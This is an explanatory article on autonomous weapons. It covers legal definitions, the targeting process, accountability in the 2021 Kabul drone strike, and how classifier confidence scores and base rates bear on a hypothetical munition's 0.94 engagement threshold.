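# Autonomous Weapons and the 0.94 Threshold: Who Decides to Strike and Who Answers for It

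## What happens between detecting a target and striking it?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it, by launching it or switching it on. Such weapons have been in service since at least 1980, when the United States Navy began using the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles closing on a warship. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts more than twenty other states that have since adopted it. Israel's Harpy dates from the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, part aircraft and part warhead, that flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it.

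For most of that time the targets were hard to confuse with anything civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, described current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a paper it reissued in March 2026. The ICRC said armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in.

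Machine learning is loosening those limits, because software can now pick out vehicles in a cluttered scene. How far this has gone in the field is unclear. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, cites reports that the V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, rates the V2U as the closest anyone has come but says nobody has yet fielded a weapon that can do all of this without an operator. Later, however, the paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

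### The targeting sequence

In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, armed forces choose targets by starting with a wide pool of candidates and narrowing it in stages. When there is time to do this deliberately, analysts locate and describe a possible target and put it on a candidate list. Others check how reliable and recent the intelligence is. A review then determines whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force, permit an attack. A commander ranks and approves the remaining targets. Before attacking, the crew must still make a positive identification, which means confirming by eye, by electronic means or in some other way that what is in front of them is the target on the list.

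Some targets turn up too late for all this, and for them there is a faster and less formal version. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (NATO puts "exploit", the gathering of intelligence from the strike, before the last step.)

Finding a missile launcher driving along a road means noticing it in a mass of video, satellite pictures and radio signals. Analysts used to do this by watching screens, but software now does much of it. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision to detect and label objects in drone video and satellite imagery. Fixing the launcher means establishing exactly where and what it is, which software can help with by comparing its shape or signals with those of known equipment. Tracking means keeping a sensor on the launcher so that the crew hits the same vehicle the analysts identified.

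Most of the human judgement happens in the fourth step, called "target". Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, check the legal and operational restrictions and get approval from an authorised commander. Software reportedly helps to rank targets, but Sari notes that judging whether intelligence is credible is hard to automate. In the next two steps, someone releases the weapon ("engage"), then someone checks what it hit and considers whether to attack again ("assess").

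Machines already play a part at every stage of the targeting process, though Sari knows of no system that automates all of it. For the foreseeable future, Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only the late tasks, mainly matching an object against a description that people have stored beforehand, because a headquarters has far more computing power and intelligence than a munition in flight. After activation, the weapon handles the last steps for one particular object, building on choices that people or other systems made earlier.

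### From sensor to strike

The sensor may be a camera, a heat detector, a radar receiver or a microphone. It produces raw measurements, such as the amount of infrared light coming from one direction or the frequency of a radio pulse.

The weapon compares the measurement with a target profile, the stored description of what it may attack. A profile can be as simple as the radar frequency of one type of air-defence battery. It can also be a set of features that software learned from thousands of labelled pictures, in which case no person wrote the description.

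The classifier is the software that labels a detected object, for example as a "launcher" or "lorry". It also gives the label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which need not equal the probability that the label is right. The engagement threshold is the lowest score at which the weapon is allowed to strike. With a threshold of 0.94, the weapon passes over an object that scores 0.93 and may attack one that scores 0.95. Checking the score against the threshold replaces the approval that a commander would ordinarily give for each individual object.

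None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a pressure mine works the same way. Its sensor is a plate, its target profile is a minimum weight, and anything heavy enough sets it off.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The best-known official definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they do not need the operator in order to fire. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons that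 attack anything other than incoming threats, once before development and again before fielding.

The directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to a tank its gunner picked out is semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not. A munition programmed to find and attack any launcher of a certain type is therefore autonomous under the directive, even though a person chose the type.

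The line is unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and the directive does not resolve this. The same weapon can also fall on either side of the line depending on how a force uses it. Anduril, the American company that makes the Altius drone, has marketed it as able to fly a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target.

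These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December 2026, no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 wording is the latest available.

The ICRC's definition is close to the American one, covering weapons that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. Its paper adds that, after activation, something in the surroundings triggers the strike by fitting a generalised profile, so the user does not know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. One practical difference is that the ICRC includes mines, while the American directive expressly excludes them.

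A third definition comes from Geneva, where a group of government experts has been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. The chair's draft is dated 5 June 2026, the same day as the White House memorandum. It covers a combination of weapons and integrated technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. The draft excludes weapons that people send at targets they have already chosen. That exclusion roughly matches the American semi-autonomous category and keeps homing missiles out of the negotiation.

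All three definitions turn on who picks the individual target. None of them depends on how clever the software is.

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people but do not themselves apply force. Examples include Project Maven and Israel's Habsora. Habsora reportedly cross-checks sources (for instance, whether a suspect telephone is at a given address) and passes suggestions to analysts. According to Sari, at least one layer of human decision always lies between such a program's output and an explosion. Sari accepts that some of these tools may reduce the operator's part to confirming what the software proposes, but a person is still involved, and the law treats the program differently from a weapon.

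CSIS thinks this boundary is in the wrong place, since software increasingly assigns targets to whole fleets of drones. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, wherever that software runs. This seems to follow from the American wording, which concerns function and doesn't mention hardware. CSIS goes further by saying the directive should also cover any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill." Read literally, that would include decision-support systems whose every suggestion a person reviews, and would remove the distinction between those systems and autonomous weapons.

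### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

A weapon's classification does not settle whether a particular strike is lawful. Three rules matter most for that.

The rule of distinction requires parties to a war to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Some things are military objectives by nature, such as a warship or a missile launcher. Others become military objectives through their use, such as a house that soldiers are firing from. The ICRC considers these much harder for an autonomous weapon to identify, since a house with a sniper inside may look like any other house to a sensor.

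Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the attacker should expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on the balance the attacker could foresee, so civilian deaths do not by themselves make it unlawful.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. They include target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a lawful military one. This duty appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. Sari points out that verification must come first, because an attacker cannot weigh civilian harm against a target's military value before establishing that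 it is a military target.

In the ICRC's view, all three rules call for human judgement about the circumstances, and people cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari doubts that anyone can complete target verification before there is a particular target.

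### The crane truck

A single invented case will serve to test these definitions and rules.

A commander activates a loitering munition over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for 40 minutes. It may attack only mobile air-defence launchers, and its engagement threshold is 0.94. Its classifier gives a parked vehicle a score of 0.96 as a launcher, and the munition dives and destroys it. The vehicle is a civilian crane truck, and the strike kills two people. No officer saw the truck before the strike, even on a screen.

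The figure of 0.94 is an illustration and is not meant to describe any weapon in service. Militaries rarely publish such settings. The limits on area, time and type of target are more realistic. Under the American directive, for example, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operators intended.

The case is in some ways legally easy. Launchers are military objectives by nature, so the commander chose a class that raises few doubts, and the crane truck was plainly civilian. The munition stayed within its area and its 40-minute limit, and it attacked an object that its classifier had labelled as a launcher with a score above the threshold. The directive calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, but this term does not identify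 anyone who chose the truck.

In the deliberate process, an officer approves a particular target and a crew confirms it before firing, so it is easy to identify who decided to strike. Here the commander approved a class of objects, an area and a period of time, and did not know the truck existed. Whoever set the threshold, possibly an engineer working months earlier, determined that a score of 0.96 would be enough for any object. The munition matched the truck to the profile using a procedure other people had designed.

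The definitions do not resolve this because, as Sari observes, "selecting" a target can mean the operator's choice of a category together with the system's discovery of an instance, or the discovery alone. It is more exact to look for the decision locus, meaning the point in the chain where it is settled that the weapon will strike this particular target, and the person or system acting there. Where was the decision locus for the crane truck?

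## How does a remotely piloted strike differ from an autonomous one?

The decision locus should be easiest to find in a strike by a remotely piloted aircraft. The aircraft has no crew on board, but people fly it over a data link, choose each target and release each weapon. The best known, the American MQ-9 Reaper, carries cameras and Hellfire missiles and can circle for many hours. If a Reaper had destroyed the crane truck, investigators could ask who watched the truck, who mistook it for a launcher and who gave permission to fire.

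### A strike by a remotely piloted aircraft

A pilot and a sensor operator, who points the cameras, fly the Reaper from a ground station that may be on another continent. They work as part of a larger team. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes an operation in Afghanistan on 26 February 2019 in which the pilots of a small surveillance drone spent six hours following a man who carried a two-way radio. An open conference call linked them to a strike cell, the headquarters team that runs strikes. A sergeant in the cell worked with its commander, a military lawyer and a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a specialist who directs aircraft onto targets. The cell also had a line to the pilots of a larger, armed drone.

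Positive identification must come before firing. In NATO doctrine, as Sari sets it out, this requires reasonable certainty that a specific person or object in a specific place is a valid military objective. When a target is found at short notice, the crew identifies it early and keeps it in view to preserve the identification.

Observations can change as people pass them along. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, describes an earlier operation in Afghanistan in which image screeners, the analysts watching the video, reported children in a group the crew was tracking. The sensor operator doubted the report, and the pilot told the JTAC there were "possible children", a weaker claim than the screeners had made. The JTAC replied that the ground force commander wanted to keep tracking the group and then attack all of it.

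Whoever holds what doctrine calls target engagement authority gives permission to fire. Legal advisers consult with the targeting staff on whether a target is lawful, but they have no authority to approve the strike.

Even in a remotely piloted strike, approving the target and approving the strike can be separate acts. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a slide indicating that President Obama approved each target of American drone strikes but not each strike.

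Once approval arrives, the pilot fires, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target to guide the missile. The same cameras then show what it hit.

### Which steps move, and where

According to Work (2021) in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, an autonomous weapon differs from a semi-autonomous one in that it is activated before its target is chosen rather than after.

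In the crane truck case, people decided before activation that mobile air-defence launchers were a lawful class of target, and they supplied the target profile, the threshold, the area and the time limit. A legal adviser could have reviewed all of this. But any estimate of civilian harm had to cover 100 square kilometres, because nobody yet knew where the munition would strike.

The software took over the search, the detection of vehicles, the classification of each one and the final confirmation. If several vehicles had qualified, it would also have ranked them by criteria people had set. Sari divides the legal duty to verify targets between operator and machine in the same way.

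An autonomous strike eliminates some of the human work. No lawyer hears a description of the vehicle, and no analyst can object that it looks like a crane. A Reaper crew watching the truck for an hour might have seen its driver lift a load of bricks, but the munition's software could only check the truck against the features in its target profile.

The United States developed a weapon much like the one in this example. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was meant to hunt ballistic-missile launchers that fired and then hid. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission ran longer.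 A data link could have let an operator send the weapon further instructions, but it would have added to the cost, and an enemy could have attacked it.

### Two real systems: the Harpy and the SPICE-250

Users of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, make most of the important choices. Before launch, they program an area for it to patrol and load a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. They do not need to know where any radar is, or whether there is one in the area. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while it searches for radar signals. When it detects one, its software compares the signal with the library, and if the match is close enough, the munition dives on the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

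Sari puts the Harpy at the conservative end of autonomous weapons because it recognises a target by the feature that defines the target's class, an active radar signal. Its users have decided that active hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the signal is evidence that such a radar is active. A crane truck emits no such signal, so a Harpy would have ignored it. But the signal does not show who is standing beside the radar.

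The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Before the mission, its software learns what a type of target looks like. As the bomb nears the target area, the software compares the view from an onboard camera with what it has learned, and the bomb homes in on a match, with or without a person supervising.

In standard use, this does not make the bomb autonomous under the American directive, because the pilot selects a target type and assigns each bomb a particular target. Rafael said in 2019 that if a bomb could not find its assigned target, whether it could attack something else depended on the user's own policy and rules of engagement. The company described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future upgrade. A force that enabled such an option would give the software a choice that the pilot normally makes.

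Sari then imagines a similar weapon with much more autonomy, as a model for legal analysis rather than an account of how anyone uses the SPICE-250. The imagined weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations are unknown. It ranks what it finds, divides its attacks among the targets and tracks each chosen vehicle until impact.

Such a weapon uses learned visual features as proxies for the facts that make something a lawful target. A launcher is a military objective because of its purpose, but the camera registers its shape. The munition in the crane truck case could therefore go wrong without malfunctioning, because a long vehicle with a raised arm may look enough like a launcher to score 0.96.

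### Borderline weapons

Many ordinary guided weapons do part of what these systems do. A satellite-guided bomb, for example, flies to fixed coordinates but does not select its target. A person supplies the coordinates, even when they are wrong and the bomb hits the wrong building.

Fire-and-forget missiles guide themselves after launch, so the crew can turn away. The AIM-9, which homes on the heat of an enemy aircraft, first saw combat in 1958. Because a person chooses the target, Work classifies these missiles as semi-autonomous.

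Weapons that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because the missile's sensor has not yet found the target when the crew fires. The United States has told the Geneva expert group that an operator generally fires such a weapon expecting it to find the intended target. Whether it does depends on how closely the crew has limited the search. The American HARM missile homes on radar signals, as the Harpy does, but a crew typically fires it at a particular radar they have already identified. In Sari's view, a missile starts to become an autonomous weapon if users let its seeker accept any radar of a given type over a wide area.

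A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if no person selects each target. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds its own vehicle to attack. The Pentagon treats the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group. The vehicles must be within an area of at most about 15 acres (6 hectares), so the crew knows roughly what the weapon could hit.

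The Phalanx gun searches for incoming missiles, identifies which are threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it hit, all without operator input. Work classes comparable air-defence systems, such as the Patriot missile battery in its automatic mode, as human-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can override. Phalanx is autonomous under the American definition, but the British government argued in 2018 that it detects targets within limits set by its controller and does not select them by its own reasoning.

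### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to send video to the operator and receive commands. A jammer overwhelms the link with radio noise. In Ukraine both sides jam heavily, and a small attack drone is especially likely to lose its signal near the end of its flight, when it flies low and close to the enemy's equipment.

The simplest remedy for jamming is to automate the last part of the flight. The operator finds and marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone's software then tracks its image and steers towards it. Jamming no longer prevents the hit, and the operator has still chosen the target. If the software loses a marked tank and follows a nearby lorry instead, the drone will hit something nobody chose, but this is a guidance error.

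Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 relied partly on this kind of limited automation. Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated when they reached designated targets. By this account, people had chosen the targets in advance, and the software kept the drones on course after they lost contact.

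Automated final guidance doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the operator has seen a target. The drone can then attack only if people gave it a target beforehand or its software can select one, so heavier jamming is a reason to automate target selection too.

The evidence that this has happened is weaker. The main example is the V2U, a Russian munition in use since February 2025 that reportedly needs no operator, but CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Reports about what a drone can do also don't show how its users set it up for a given attack.

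Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the operator stays in control until impact.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

An American drone strike in Kabul shows how much can go wrong when people choose the target. Three days before the strike, a bombing by the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the city's airport, where the United States was completing its evacuation. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

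General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, described the day almost minute by minute in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car for eight hours. In the afternoon, men loaded it with items that analysts took to be explosives. At 4:51 it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and at 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit it.

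The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

The crews followed the same Corolla all day, but it had been the wrong car from the start. Keeping a target in view can ensure that the missile hits the vehicle people chose, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief about who is inside.

The chain of command is largely public, but accounts differ on who made the final decision. Gulf News' *Botched drone strike in Kabul started with wrong car* reports that McKenzie had delegated strike authority to the strike cell commander several days earlier. Geographical Imaginations (2023) places that commander at Al Udeid air base in Qatar but says Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground force commander at Kabul airport, gave the final authorisation. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* also says Donahue approved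 the launch. However, the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*, from soon after McKenzie's briefing, quotes Kirby as saying the decision was made "by the strike cell commander in Kabul."

Because people had made the decision, an investigator could ask them why. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Said concluded that the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly connected to this house and this car. Confirmation bias then made innocent acts look suspicious. The bag, for instance, seemed suspicious because the airport bomber had also used a computer bag.

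Said also found that the teams supporting the strike cell could send it more context only through a secure chat, and that the video showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians. An inquiry into the crane truck could recover the score of 0.96 and perhaps the image behind it, but the munition's operators could not explain why the truck was mistaken for a launcher, because they never saw it.

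The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, disciplined nobody for the strike, although McKenzie had said that he was "fully responsible" for it. Said found no violation of law, negligence or dereliction of duty, according to CBS News, and left accountability to the chain of command. Austin then asked for recommendations from McKenzie, who had delegated the authority to strike, and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 2021, in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*, that neither made any recommendation on accountability. Schifrin, in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, quotes the Pentagon as blaming "a breakdown in process", and not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

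Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, object to this way of assessing blame. Many people contribute to a drone strike, and each may know only part of the situation. If an inquiry asks each of them separately whether they knew civilians would die, the answer will probably be no every time, and no one will be found responsible. Talbert and Wolfendale think people can still deserve blame if their ignorance came from caring too little about the risk to civilians.

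A known chain of command also does not guarantee public disclosure. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* relays a New York Times finding that military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. The newspaper obtained 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan* (2023).

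McKenzie stressed that this was a self-defence strike against what his forces believed was an imminent threat, and that most strikes allow more time to study a target. But drone video has misled people elsewhere. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines a 2014 Israeli attack on a Gaza beach that killed four children whom a drone team had identified as Hamas fighters. Israel later said its forces could not have recognised them as children from the aerial pictures, although its attorney general accepted that they were easy to recognise as children from the ground. Krebs also cites an experiment on emergency decision-making in which nearly all participants missed important changes that the live video did not show but other sources reported.

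Work hopes that better software will reduce such mistakes. He reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those errors. This is a serious argument for automation when the task is to tell one kind of object from another, as with the crane truck. The argument is weaker for the Kabul strike, because software could have correctly labelled the car as a white Corolla and the strike would have been just as wrong.

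### Who knows what, and when

The table compares the Kabul strike with the crane truck case.

| Moment | Remotely piloted strike (Kabul) | Autonomous strike (crane truck) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Commanders know the reported threat and the rules of engagement, but not which car they will attack. | The commander knows the target class, area and time limit, but not which object the munition will attack. |
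| When the vehicle is found | Crews and analysts see the Corolla and form a belief about it. | The software gives the truck a label and a score of 0.96. No officer knows the truck is there. |
| At approval | The approving officer knows which car it is and why the strike cell suspects it. | The commander approved the mission earlier, without knowing about the truck. |
| At the strike | The crew knows which car it is firing at and where. It does not know that children are nearby. | The munition dives on the truck. No officer knows what it is about to hit. |
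| Afterwards | Analysts can review hours of video, and investigators can question the people who chose the car. | Investigators depend on evidence from the site and any data the munition sent back. They can question people only about the settings and the mission. |

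## What does a confidence score of 0.94 tell you about a target?

The munition attacked the crane truck because its classifier scored the truck 0.96 as a launcher, above the engagement threshold of 0.94. If launchers are rare in the area, the chance that a vehicle with that score is a launcher may be about one in three, rather than 96%, even when the software works exactly as it did in testing.

### How a classifier produces a score

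*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar systems, divides recognition into two stages. Detection finds the parts of an image that may contain a target, and classification names what is there.

The classifier receives its part of the image as a grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers usually respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to combinations of these, such as a long flat body with a raised arm. Developers train the network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting the arithmetic to raise the score of the correct label.

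The last layer produces one raw number for each label. Suppose a vehicle gets 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "car". A standard formula called softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. For "launcher" this gives 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94.

Softmax makes the scores look like probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that they match how often the label is right. If further training doubled the raw numbers to 8, 2 and 0, the label would stay the same and the score would rise to 0.997, without any new information about the vehicle. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), neural networks tend to be overconfident, partly because training can fit the scores too closely to the training pictures without changing how many labels are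 wrong.

Each score is also relative to the other labels on the list. If the network sees a crane truck and the list has no label for one, it divides the score among the labels it has, and "launcher" may get most of it.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among objects scored 0.94, 94% are what the label says. To check this, developers take objects whose type is already known and that were not in the training data, and group them by score. They compare the average score in each group with the share the classifier labelled correctly. The table makes this comparison for 1,000 vehicles that an imaginary classifier labelled as launchers.

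| Score | Vehicles | Average score | Really launchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 100 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 100 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.09 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 73% | 0.12 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 600 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 |

A vehicle scored 0.94 belongs in the bottom row, where only 80% were launchers. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) defines it as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of objects in each group. Here the error is (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.09) + (0.2 × 0.12) + (0.6 × 0.15), or 0.128. A perfectly calibrated classifier would get 0. For a weapon, the bottom row matters more than the average, because the weapon attacks only objects with high scores.

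Developers can often repair poor calibration. One method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant chosen to fit labelled data. Dividing 8, 2 and 0 by two, for example, brings the score of 0.997 back to 0.94. But as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out, the method assumes that the labelled data come from the same conditions as the objects the classifier will later classify. In new conditions calibration often fails, and the scores may be too high or too low by amounts that vary with the type of object.

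Calibration can get much worse when conditions change. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-reading program's calibration error was more than ten times as large on a new collection of images as on the kind it had trained on. In *RoboJev* (2026), the calibration error of a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task rose from 0.032 to 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its scores were often too low. Scores can also be unreliable when conditions haven't changed. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) applied a statistical test to an image classifier and found that its raw scores were poorly calibrated even on its own training pictures.

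### A threshold, an accuracy rate and a chance of error

People easily confuse a threshold of 0.94 with an accuracy of 94%, or with a 6% chance that a strike is wrong.

The 0.94 threshold is a setting and doesn't measure how accurate the classifier is. Raising it usually means fewer false positives but more missed launchers, so someone has to decide how to balance the two errors.

Accuracy is a test result, the share of all the objects in a test that the classifier labelled correctly. It combines two kinds of mistake that matter very differently to people on the ground. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measures them separately:

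- False negative rate = missed targets / (missed targets + correct matches)
- False discovery rate = false positives / (false positives + correct matches)

The false discovery rate comes closest to measuring how often a strike would be wrong. It depends on what is in the area as well as on the classifier and the threshold.

### Twenty launchers among a thousand vehicles

Suppose the munition's search area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The base rate, the share of real targets among everything the weapon will examine, is therefore 2%. Suppose also that 90% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles pass the threshold.

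| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Pass the threshold | 18 | about 20 | about 38 |
| Do not pass | 2 | about 960 | about 962 |

About 38 vehicles pass, and 18 of them are launchers, so about 48% of the matches are correct. A munition that picked a match at random would be slightly more likely to hit another vehicle than a launcher. Only 2% of the other vehicles pass, but there are 49 times as many of them as launchers.

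The classifier is still about 98% accurate in this area because it correctly rejects roughly 960 vehicles. A program that never labelled anything a launcher would also be 98% accurate.

If the manufacturer had tested the same classifier on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, 450 of the launchers and 10 of the others would have passed. Its accuracy would have been 94%, and 98% of its matches would have been right. The manufacturer could truthfully report both figures, but a commander could not tell from them that about half the matches in this area would be wrong. For 94% of the matches here to be right, the share of other vehicles that pass would have to fall from 2% to about 0.12%, or one in 850, without the classifier missing any more launchers.

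By the same arithmetic, 98% of the weapon's matches would be right in an area where half the vehicles are launchers, as in the manufacturer's test. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues more generally that no weapon has a single reliability figure. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a desert, and a trained soldier who keeps the sand out will get better results from it than a novice.

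### Correcting a single score

The 48% figure is an average over every vehicle that passes the 0.94 threshold, including those with scores very close to 1. A vehicle that barely passes is less likely than that to be a launcher.

Suppose the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the test set that was half launchers, and that launchers and other vehicles look the same in the search area as they did in the test, so only the proportion of launchers has changed. In the test, vehicles that scored 0.94 included 94 launchers for every 6 other vehicles, or odds of 15.7 to 1. The odds before classification were even, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by 15.7.

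In the search area the starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The same evidence still multiplies them by 15.7:

15.7 × 1/49 = 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 are a probability of 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24%. The crane truck's score of 0.96 multiplies the prior odds by 24, which gives odds of 0.49 to 1, or a probability of about 33%.

A vehicle in this area would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being a launcher, and about 0.9987 to have a 94% chance. Calibration is hard to check at a score that high, because a calibrated classifier would be wrong about only one in 770 objects with that score. Testers would need thousands of examples to see more than a few mistakes.

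The correction also requires knowing the base rate, which a force hunting hidden launchers may not know. If the area held 100 launchers among its 1,000 vehicles, a vehicle with a score of 0.94 would have about a 64% chance of being a launcher. With 5 launchers, the chance would be about 7%.

### Repeated looks

A munition that circles for 40 minutes may examine the same vehicle many times. If a harmless vehicle has a 0.5% chance of passing the threshold at each look, and the looks are independent, it has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of never passing in 200 looks, and therefore a 63% chance of at least one false match. Even with four looks, the chance of a false match is 2%, the rate used for each vehicle above. Estimating the risk over a whole mission therefore requires both the error rate per image and the number of images the software will examine.

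Real looks are not independent. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Two successive video frames likewise show the same truck in the same light. If the truck doesn't resemble a launcher in the first frame, it probably won't in the second, so the true risk is usually lower than 63%.

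Designers can also require several matches before the weapon may strike. If looks were independent, requiring two matches in a row would cut the risk over 200 looks from 63% to about 0.5%. But correlation weakens this safeguard too, because a crane arm that scores 0.96 in one frame will probably get a similar score in the next.

A match from a different angle or another kind of sensor is better evidence. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American military, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that he looked for several overlapping sources before accepting a positive identification. In the calculation above, a second, independent sensor could multiply the odds again, and one that was 49 times as likely to respond to a launcher as to another vehicle would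 cancel out the low base rate.

### Tests of military target recognition

All these calculations assume that objects in the field look as they did in testing, and they can be badly wrong when the objects look different. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data. The article doesn't name the program or give the number of images, so his account is an anecdote that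 others can't check.

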